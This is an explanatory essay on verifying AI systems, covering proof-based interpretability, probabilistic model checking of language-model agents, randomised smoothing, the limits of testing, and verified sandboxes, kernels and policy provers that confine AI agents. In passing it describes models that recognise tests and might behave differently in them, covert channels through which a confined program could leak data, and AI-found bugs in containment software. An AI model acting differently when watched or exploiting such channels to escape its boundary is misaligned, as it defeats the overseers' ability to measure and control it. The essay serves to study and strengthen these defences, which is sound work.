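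This makes proof length a way to grade an explanation. A short proof has to skip most cases, and only a true fact about the network can justify skipping them. A mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound or no proof, even though it can sound convincing in words. The evidence linking proof length to understanding still comes from one kind of toy model and proof strategies devised by one team.

The main obstacle was the random-looking noise that remained in the weights after the team subtracted the simple pattern. The individual errors were small and probably largely cancelled out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination at every step, and these allowances add up. The problem would probably be much worse in larger networks, which have many more steps.

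In a 2025 successor, "Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks", Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 pairs to combine. Their explanation of the networks led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations missed something important.

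A proof that runs three times as fast as exhaustive checking is useful evidence for an explanation when a model has 14,400 possible inputs, but the same speedup would make no practical difference for a language model, which has roughly 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A compact proof about a language model would need to explain nearly all of the model's relevant behaviour, and so far researchers can explain only fragments.

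## Guarantees stated as probabilities

Nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive, let alone prove something useful about its answer to each one. A weaker guarantee would give a figure for how often errors occur, as the proof about Rabin's primality test does. People can calculate this figure from a mathematical model of the system or estimate it from trials.

Random behaviour doesn't rule out this kind of guarantee, and some protocols work only because they are random. When two devices on a wireless network transmit at the same moment, they garble each other's messages. If both waited for the same fixed time before trying again, they would collide forever. Suppose instead that each device tosses a coin to decide whether to send in the next time slot or the one after. They collide again only if the coins match, so the chance that they are still colliding after 10 rounds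 is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

Lecture notes from PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, list wireless networks, Bluetooth and FireWire among the real protocols that use randomness.

### Markov chains and PCTL

The two devices form a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states (here "colliding" and "clear") and, for each state, the probability of moving to each state next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

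In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson extended temporal logic to cover requirements on such chains. In their logic, PCTL, the formula

P≥0.999 [ F≤10 clear ]

means that the probability of reaching "clear" within 10 steps is at least 0.999. This is true of the two devices, because 1 − 1/1,024 is about 0.99902. A PCTL formula is simply true or false, as Katoen explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, even though the system it describes is random. PRISM and a similar tool, Storm, calculate the probability and compare it with the threshold.

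Now take an AI agent that has a 0.001 chance of breaking a rule at each step, whatever happened before. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

| Chance of a violation per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A user who will accept a 1 percent chance of a violation in 1,000 steps needs the chance at each step to be about 0.001 percent. An error rate that seems negligible for a single answer can be far too high for an agent working over many steps.

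Many tasks have no fixed length. Suppose that at each step the agent finishes with probability 0.01, breaks a rule with probability 0.001, and otherwise carries on. If x is the probability that it ever breaks a rule, then

x = 0.001 + 0.989x

because an agent that carries on is back where it started. This gives x = 0.001/0.011, or about 9 percent. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and model checkers can solve millions of them together.

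### Language models in small worlds

An agent's environment is often random too, and the agent's choices determine which parts of it the agent encounters. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) modelled a language model's choices in such an environment as a finite Markov chain that the model checker Storm could check (*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*).

One task is to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes, to reach a frisbee in the far corner. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. An ordinary program writes a prompt that describes the lake and gives the current square, runs the language model, and reads a direction from its reply. The program then adds to the chain every square the move could lead to, and repeats the process for each new square. When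 no new squares turn up, the chain is complete, and Storm calculates the exact probability that the agent falls into the water.

The researchers fixed the random seed so the same prompt always got the same reply. The only randomness left in the chain comes from the ice. The chain doesn't need to include squares that the model's choices can never lead to.

The other tasks were driving a taxi to a petrol station before it ran out of fuel and trading shares without going bankrupt. The researchers checked five small open models and compared them with conventional policies, which are small networks trained by trial and error on each task.

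| Model | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading because the requirement was only to stay out of the water, and the agent never reaches the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, but even the shortest path to the frisbee crosses seven squares. The chain's ten transitions are consistent with a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row.

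The results also apply to the combination of the prompt, the model and the program that reads the model's replies. DeepSeek gave two invalid answers in the taxi task, and the program has to handle such replies, for example by substituting a default action. DeepSeek also took over four hours to build a chain of 17 states for the lake task, probably because it writes out its reasoning before each answer.

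These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores matter less than the method. The method's main restriction is that the model must be memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state and is always the same in that state. A working agent's next command depends on everything it has read and done so far. In principle the state could include this whole history, but with just 10 possible commands at each step, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 steps. The method also needs a finite model of the environment, which is easy to write for a frozen lake but which nobody has for the internet.

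### Chains of text and chains learned from data

Fixing the seed removes the model's own randomness from the analysis, but Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) included it in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. They modeled text generation as a Markov chain in which each state is a piece of text and each step adds a token. Tens of thousands of tokens can come next, so they kept only the most likely ones, stopping when the probabilities added up to 80 percent or when they had 15 tokens. They grouped all the others into a single "other" state.

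One test started with the words "The player won because" and checked whether the next five tokens would refer to a man or a woman. For the model Mistral, this required about 260,000 states and more than 13 hours. The probability was 3.65 percent for text that leaned male and 0.3 percent for text that leaned female.

These numbers are exact for the text that the researchers kept, but they may have kept only a small part of it. If each step keeps 80 percent of the probability, five steps keep

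0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

and the limit of 15 tokens could make this lower still. So 3.65 percent is really a lower bound. To show that something is unlikely, we need an upper bound, which has to treat all the discarded text as a possible failure. Here that bound would be around 70 percent. The wording of the prompt matters too. Replacing "player" with a near-synonym, such as "athlete" or "contestant", changed the probability of male-leaning text considerably.

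Another approach is to learn a Markov chain from recordings of an agent at work. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a tool that reduces each moment in a recording to the facts that a safety rule depends on, such as whether the user has logged in. It counts how often each reduced state follows another and converts the counts into probabilities. It keeps collecting recordings until it has enough to estimate the probabilities within a chosen margin of error, at a chosen level of confidence.

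Reducing the states makes the chain small enough to check, but the reduced states may no longer have the Markov property. Two moments can be identical in everything the rule covers even though the agent is about to do quite different things. The method is also rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study, ProbGuard, that treated safety as a matter of probability, and none that used PRISM-style PCTL checking on the plans of language-model agents.

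A correct theorem about a mathematical model can also have little bearing on the system being modelled. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) study the loop in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. They model the loop as a chain of four stages, where each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts if δ is 0.5. They report that more than 90,000 trials matched this prediction, but the trials simulated only the chain, without a language model or verifier, so they mostly confirm the arithmetic. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's success rate often changes. If the specification is impossible to meet, δ is zero and the loop never succeeds.

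### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used randomness to get robustness guarantees for networks too large for most deterministic verifiers. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

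Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so

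R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The formula comes from working out how far a change to the picture could shift the votes. Moving the picture by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/s and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. In this example, a move of 0.3 leaves the winning answer with at least 75 percent of the votes, and a move of 0.64 could tie the two answers at 50 percent.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 3/255 to each, or a much larger change to a few.

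Smoothing works on very large networks because it only has to run them. It needs no bounds on individual units, and the number of units doesn't matter. But running the network only gives estimates of pA and pB. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the practical version of the formula, which uses a lower confidence limit for pA and an upper one for pB.

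Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1 percent chance that a guarantee was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, this shows only that pA is above about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2s, or 1.6 when s is 0.5. In their tests, standard smoothing took 14 seconds per picture.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In one comparison, a network with s = 0.25 labelled 87 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but could guarantee none of its labels at a radius of 1. With s = 1, it labelled only 48 percent correctly but could guarantee 19 percent at that radius. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another network to choose the noise level for each picture. They must also show that this choice stays the same for nearby pictures, and they use smoothing for that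 too.

Certified accuracy has risen since Cohen's original method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) first removes most of the noise with an image-generating network and trains the classifier on pictures where this goes badly. It reports these results for CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Cohen's original method | Denoising method, 2025 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 69.6% |
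| 0.5 | 43.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 46.6% |

Most of the progress has been at the larger radii. In the same comparison, another method from 2019 had already reached 74.9 percent at a radius of 0.25 and 63.4 percent at 0.5.

For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 kinds of object, the 2025 method reached 74 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 29 percent at 3. Those results come from only 100 pictures, so the margin of error on the 74 percent is about 9 points either way. A radius of 0.5 is also small. If an attacker spreads that change evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, each colour value changes by only a third of one brightness step out of 255.

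*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images almost ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, objects that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false guarantee is too high where security is critical. This seems too strict as a general rule, because deterministic verifiers have bugs and anyone who needs a smaller chance of error can use more samples. A better objection is that each picture needs thousands of runs of the network.

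Randomized smoothing can also be applied to some language models. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or hostile. In four tests, certified accuracy was between 59 and 82 percent, while 91 to 100 percent of the correct answers survived actual attacks. Part of the gap exists because certified accuracy also counts answers that were wrong before any attack as failures. The rest may be due to cautious bounds from only 200 samples, or to weak attacks. Chatbots are harder to smooth because two free-form replies are rarely the same, so there may be no most common answer.

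### What a clean test record shows

Most claims about the reliability of AI systems come from ordinary testing, where the same statistics apply. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If we rule out any value of p that would make such luck less than 5 percent likely, the upper limit on p is close to

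3/n

because e^−3 is about 0.05. A hundred successes in a row therefore leave room for a failure rate of 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001, which is what the agent with 1,000 steps needed, takes about 300,000 successes. If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim. And if the developers fix the fault by retraining the model, strictly speaking the count starts again.

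The 5 percent matters when many people run tests. If 20 systems all fail at exactly the maximum rate, on average one will pass by luck.

Running 300,000 trials of an AI agent might be expensive but possible. For aircraft software, though, regulators want fewer than about one catastrophic failure per 10^9 flight hours, and demonstrating that would take 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could establish such reliability by testing.

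Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written separately failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. The same difficulty applies to using one language model to check another, especially if both were trained on similar text.

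Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an observer should expect next. If a system has run for t hours without failing and the observer knows little else about it, the chance that it will run for another u hours without failing is roughly

t / (t + u)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only about an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An observer can be more confident if they already have good reasons to trust the system, such as a proof or a long record with similar designs. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons, not the test.

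### Where the numbers stop applying

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, an assumption that is easy to violate when testing a language model. A tester could collect 300,000 answers by running 300 prompts 1,000 times each. The random draws would be independent, and the result would be very informative about those 300 prompts. But for new prompts, the sample size is closer to 300, so as many as 1 percent of them might still cause regular failures.

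Independence between the steps of an agent's task is also doubtful, because an agent that has misunderstood something may make many related mistakes. If the chance of a violation at each of 1,000 steps is 0.001, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if all the violations fall in the same 0.1 percent of tasks, to 100 percent, if every task has exactly one. Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, so 1,000 steps at 0.00001 each give at most 1 percent.

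A tester can also treat each whole task as one trial. About 300 tasks without a violation are then enough to show that fewer than 1 percent of tasks contain one, regardless of how mistakes cluster within a task. The tasks must still be independent of each other and resemble those that users will give the agent.

That resemblance may not last. Suppose one task in a million involves moving a database, and the agent breaks a rule every time it does this. A random test of 300,000 tasks would probably contain no such task, and the agent would pass. A new customer who moves a database in one task out of 100 would see a failure rate of 1 percent, a thousand times the limit the test seemed to establish. In general, if no kind of task becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. This bound is useful when someone can estimate k, but that is hard to do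 because people tend to give a more capable agent new kinds of work.

Attackers change the inputs on purpose. Even someone trying prompts at random would need only about 69,000 tries for a 50% chance of finding a failure that has a probability of 0.00001 per prompt, and attackers learn from each attempt. Testing each request only once can hide the problem. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) found that models with equally clean results could differ greatly in their probability of giving a harmful answer.

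Randomised smoothing holds up better against attackers than a test record, whose probabilities depend on where the inputs come from. The smoothing guarantee covers every change within the radius, because the defender adds fresh noise after the attacker has chosen a change. Rabin's primality test has the same advantage, since its error bound holds for any number someone submits.

Finally, the statistics assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and repeating the test would not have revealed this.

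A language model can do this without being programmed to. Test prompts often look artificial, and a model can notice. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in it, though it may not, and the 3/n rule doesn't account for this. Testers can make their tasks more realistic or examine records of actual use. But showing a failure rate below 0.00001 from those records would require checking about 300,000 of them without finding a failure, and the system would already be in use by then.

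## Verifying the boundary around an AI system

If a model may behave differently in use than in tests, it helps to have a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting its behaviour. One way is to verify the software that limits the model instead of the model itself. The seL4 proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, so it applies to a language model as much as to a text editor.

### Lampson's confinement problem

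Suppose a customer gives private accounts to a tax program that someone else wrote. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) points out that even if the program can't touch any other data, it can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the accounts to the program's owner. Preventing the leak is the confinement problem. Lampson wanted a solution that would keep any program from leaking, even if confinement might stop the program from working.

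Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels include files that one program writes and another reads. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, are meant to carry information to the owner. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program affects how busy the computer is, and other programs can detect that. The signal is noisy, but he observed that a suitable code can get a message through however small the effect is, unless it is zero.

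Cutting the program off from everything else would prevent leaks, but he considered this quite impractical. He proposed instead letting the customer decide in advance what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program to a pace the customer had set. Where this is too expensive, the customer can accept some leakage, up to a limit.

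A limit on how fast data can leak protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about four minutes. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 50,000 years.

A language model's reply is a much wider legitimate channel than a bill, which Lampson thought could be restricted to tens of bits or fewer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of 500 tokens can carry up to

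500 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 7,800 bits

Sensible text would carry far less than this. But the customer can't specify the reply in advance, because a customer who already knew it wouldn't need the model.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, even if some of them wrote malicious programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is authorised. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

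1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third requirement, nobody could be sure that the other two were met. Anderson applied all three to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but suspended that check for most of the operating system, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and several teams had broken into it. Anderson added that if such a team failed to break into a system, the system's security would still be unknown, which is much the same as Dijkstra's point about testing.

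In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a ranking of secure systems, called the Orange Book. The top class, A1, required a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the part of the system that enforced it. Developers had to show that the specification matched the model, partly by formal proof, and to estimate the capacity of every covert channel they found. They could use informal arguments to connect the specification to the code. The Orange Book left proofs about source code to a future class, noting that they had turned out to be difficult.

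Few products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation designed a hypervisor (a program that lets several operating systems share one machine) for this class, but cancelled it in 1990. Speed was one difficulty. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, argued in a 1975 reply to Lampson that designers could easily close the storage and legitimate channels, but that closing the covert ones would slow systems down unreasonably.

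### seL4's isolation theorems

seL4 comes close to Anderson's requirements, and its proofs reach the level of code that the Orange Book put off. Programs on seL4 need a capability, a kind of unforgeable token, for everything they use. Suppose a machine runs an AI agent, a mail program and a payroll database. The policy lets the agent write to an outbox that the mail program reads, and gives it no other access to either.

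*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) proves two theorems about such policies. By the integrity theorem, when the kernel acts on the agent's behalf, it changes only what the policy lets the agent change, so the payroll data stays as it was. The authority confinement theorem limits how capabilities can spread. Without it, the agent might acquire a capability for the payroll database and then use it legitimately. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) describes the policy as an outer limit, within which programs can hand out access as they choose.

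These theorems don't stop the agent from reading the payroll. Klein and colleagues also describe a proof about information flow, which requires comparing two runs of the machine. Let s and t be states that look identical to the agent but contain different payrolls. Slightly simplified, the theorem is

If s ≈ t, s → s′ and t → t′, then s′ ≈ t′

where ≈ means "looks the same to the agent". If the agent can't tell the states apart now, it still can't after the next step, so it never learns anything about the payroll.

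The theorem requires the kernel to run the partitions on a fixed timetable. Otherwise, the agent could learn how busy payroll was from the timing of its own turns. If payroll is given 30 percent of the time and has nothing to do, that time is wasted, which is the kind of drawback Lipner had in mind. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that devices can't bypass the kernel to write to memory.

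The model used in seL4's proof has no clock, so the proof doesn't cover leaks through the time an operation takes. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues, some of whom had worked on seL4, proposed dividing up or clearing the hardware that partitions share, but found that the processors of the time didn't fully support this. I'd therefore trust seL4's theorems more for keeping an agent from changing things than for keeping it from learning a short secret.

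### Hypervisors and processors

Few companies will move their software to a new kernel, so some teams have verified a small part of a system already in use. In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues reorganised KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, around a core of about 3,800 lines. They proved in Coq that the core protects the secrecy and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. In December 2025 Amazon announced a similar component for its cloud servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with proofs in Isabelle.

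Other teams have tried to justify the assumption that the hardware is correct. An ordinary pointer is a number, which a faulty program can change to point anywhere. CHERI, a set of processor extensions, replaces it with a 128-bit capability containing an address and the limits of the memory it may reach, plus a separate bit that marks it as genuine. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of the main security properties of Morello, Arm's prototype of the design. The proofs cover the architecture, which defines what each instruction does. A flaw in it would appear in every chip that followed it, and would probably be impossible to fix once the chips were in use.

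A chip may still fail to follow its architecture. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that a small processor's circuit performs the same memory operations as the official specification, for any stream of instructions of any length. But that processor is a 32-bit design for embedded devices, and Morello is a 64-bit one, so the two proofs don't combine into a guarantee about one machine. Large AI models also run mostly on graphics processors, which neither proof covers.

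### Simplex

Control engineers have a similar method for machines that must keep moving. In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which combines a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify with a simple, verified one that is slower or less comfortable. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

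Sha illustrated this with sorting. A system can run a fast, unproved sorting program, check that the result is in order, and fall back on a slow but simple method if it isn't. He also cited the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

The automatic braking car can use the same arrangement. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking when an obstacle is about 22 metres away. The car needs slightly more room if the complex controller might accelerate in that tenth of a second. The proof covers the brakes and the switching rule. It holds however badly the complex controller drives, but it depends on the sensors detecting the obstacle.

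The method also needs a simple controller that is always safe. A car can usually brake, but the safe action for an AI agent is less obvious. Stopping an agent is simple, but stopping it halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish.

### A shield on a small grid

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. This is a problem when some errors are unacceptable. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed putting an ordinary program, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield is computed from a safety rule and a model of the environment, and it replaces any action that could lead to a violation of the rule.

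Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from square 4 to square 6 on this floor:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 (start) | 5 (ramp down to 8) | 6 (delivery) |
| 7 | 8 (ramp right to 9) | 9 (stairwell) |

The robot can move one square up, down, left or right, but on a ramp it rolls to the next square whatever it tries to do. The safety rule is that it never enters square 9. To calculate the shield, a program starts with every other square and removes those from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding the stairwell:

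1. It removes 8, because the robot would roll into 9.
2. It removes 5, because the robot would roll into 8.
3. Each remaining square has a move to another remaining square, so the calculation stops.

The safe squares are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the shield allows only moves that end on one of them. At square 4, the learner chooses "right" because the delivery point is two squares to the right. The shield blocks this and moves the robot up instead. The robot can still reach the delivery point in four moves, going through squares 1, 2 and 3.

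Moving onto square 5 does not itself break a rule, because the stairwell is still two steps away. A filter that checked only the next square would allow the move. Such a filter would block one of the 15 possible moves from the safe squares, while the shield blocks five.

If an action can have several results, as on a slippery floor, the shield allows it only if all of them are safe. This guarantee holds from the start of training, before the learner has learned anything. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners often learned faster too. However, a learner that never experiences the ramp may not learn to avoid it, so the shield may have to stay in place after training.

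The shield is reliable only if its map is accurate. If someone turned square 2 into another ramp leading down to 5 and didn't update the map, the shield would steer the robot towards the stairwell. Larger maps also cause state explosion. For example, ten robots on a floor of 100 squares have about 10^20 possible arrangements.

### Asking a solver about permissions

An AI agent's permissions are easier to model than its surroundings, because people have already written them down as rules. Suppose an agent works under a policy that allows a request if it only reads, or if the resource has the tag "test". The operator wants to be sure that the agent can never write to the customer database. An SMT solver can look for a request that the policy allows and the operator forbids:

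(action = read ∨ tag = test) ∧ action = write ∧ resource = customers

The solver returns "satisfiable" with an example, a request to write to the customer database when the database has the tag "test". Perhaps nobody has ever given the database that tag, but nothing in the policy prevents it. If the operator adds a rule that forbids all writing to the customer database, the formula becomes unsatisfiable. The policy then blocks every such write, including requests no tester would have thought of.

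Amazon was using this method for its cloud customers' policies by 2018, when John Backes and colleagues described a tool called Zelkova. Zelkova can check, for example, whether a policy makes stored files public, or whether a new policy allows anything the old one didn't. By 2022 Amazon was running about a billion solver queries a day. Most customers never see a formula, because Amazon's engineers wrote the common questions once for everyone.

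Comparing two versions of a rule is useful when AI agents edit the rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) considers a policy that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. Someone might shorten it to "production and port 80, or port 443", which also allows port 443 outside production. A tester could find the difference by trying all 131,072 combinations of port and environment, but file names and web addresses have far too many possible values to test this way.

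Similar tools are now available for AI agents. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs each agent in a sandbox and checks its outgoing requests from outside. It can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. Real passwords stay outside the sandbox, and a supervisor program inserts them only after a request passes the checks. OpenShell's policy prover, which dates from September 2026, checks a policy before anyone adopts it. The prover either shows that the policy's modelled permissions stay within the operator's limits or gives an action that exceeds them.

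ShoreGuard's *Policy prover* offers ready-made questions, such as whether an agent could send data to a destination that isn't on an approved list. If the answer is yes, the tool shows the program, destination and port involved.

OpenShell follows two of Anderson's requirements fairly closely, since it puts enforcement out of the agent's reach and sends every action through it. The third is harder to meet. The prover checks the policy, but not the supervisor, the sandbox or the Linux kernel that enforce it, so a proved policy could still be enforced incorrectly.

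### Harm that a proved boundary allows

A proof can also start from the wrong settings. The seL4 white paper limits its security guarantees to "a correctly configured seL4-based system". If the operator accidentally gives the agent a capability for the payroll database, the kernel will let the agent use it. A policy prover can catch many such mistakes, but only if the operator has stated the right limits and its model matches the services in use. For example, if a password grants more access than the operator recorded, the prover's answer would be wrong even though its logic is valid.

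Permitted actions can cause harm too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, separates checks on what an AI system tells people from rules on what it may do, such as whether an agent may issue a refund. Suppose the rule allows refunds of up to $100. An agent that wrongly issued 1,000 refunds of $100 would pay out $100,000 without breaking the rule. A daily limit would reduce the damage, but no general rule can separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones. An agent allowed to write code can also introduce a serious flaw, and someone may then run that code with more permissions than the agent had. Lampson's rule was that anything a confined program calls must be confined or trusted, but few companies apply this to AI-written code.

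The other kind of harm in Lampson's example was doing the job badly. He saw no general technical remedy for this except certifying the program, though he thought the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence. That is less reassuring with an AI system whose mistakes can look like good work. Every useful permission leaves some room for harm, but a tight boundary can still rule out the worst cases.

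Finally, most boundaries in use depend on software that nobody has proved correct. In December 2026 Anthropic published the results of using its models to look for bugs in such software. Help Net Security reports more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Some of these may only make the verifier reject safe programs, which would not be a security hole. The verifier belongs to the same family as the interval analysers described earlier, but its code can have bugs even if the method is sound. Anthropic also found several dozen flaws in how the Rust compiler checks types, and one in Caliptra, a component that is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved firmware.

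Newer models are better at finding such bugs. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have remembered the older bugs from their training data, but on the nine bugs that none of them recognised, the numbers still rose from zero to one to five. Maintainers can use the same models to repair their software first. Until they do, an unproved boundary is safe partly because nobody has found its remaining flaws, and better models are more likely to find them. The seL4 theorems cover every program that could run on the kernel, so within the limits of their formal model, a more capable program has no advantage in getting past the boundary.

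## Proposals to prove AI safe against a model of the world

A verified boundary can control which switches an AI system operates, but operating a permitted switch might still black out a city. To rule that out, a verifier needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts the effects of the system's actions. Several researchers have proposed building such models and letting powerful AI systems act only when someone has proved, relative to the model, that the results will be acceptable.

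### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. The 17 researchers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier set out why learned systems are hard to verify. They want AI to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, with a stated limit on how often serious harm may occur. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

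Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves either that the AI system meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to is below some limit. A power grid makes a good example because engineers already have equations for it, though Dalrymple and colleagues don't work through one.

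In Britain, the generators in power stations turn in step with the grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If one station fails, the other generators make up the missing energy from their own motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A simple world model gives the rate of fall as

50 × L / 2E Hz per second

where L is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. The model allows any one source of up to 1 gigawatt to fail at any moment, and assumes that batteries fully replace the lost power within 5 seconds. The specification is that the frequency never falls to 48.8 Hz, the point at which automatic equipment in Britain starts cutting off customers.

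Suppose an AI system plans which power stations to run each hour. The verifier takes the worst case, in which the grid loses a full gigawatt and the batteries do nothing until the fifth second:

| Stored energy in the plan | Largest fall | Lowest frequency | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 200 | 0.63 Hz | 49.37 Hz | accepted |
| 150 | 0.83 Hz | 49.17 Hz | accepted |
| 100 | 1.25 Hz | 48.75 Hz | rejected |

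The third plan might be the cheapest on a windy day, since most wind farms add little stored energy of this kind. The verifier's check also covers every smaller failure, because a smaller loss makes the frequency fall more slowly. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system chose the plan, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

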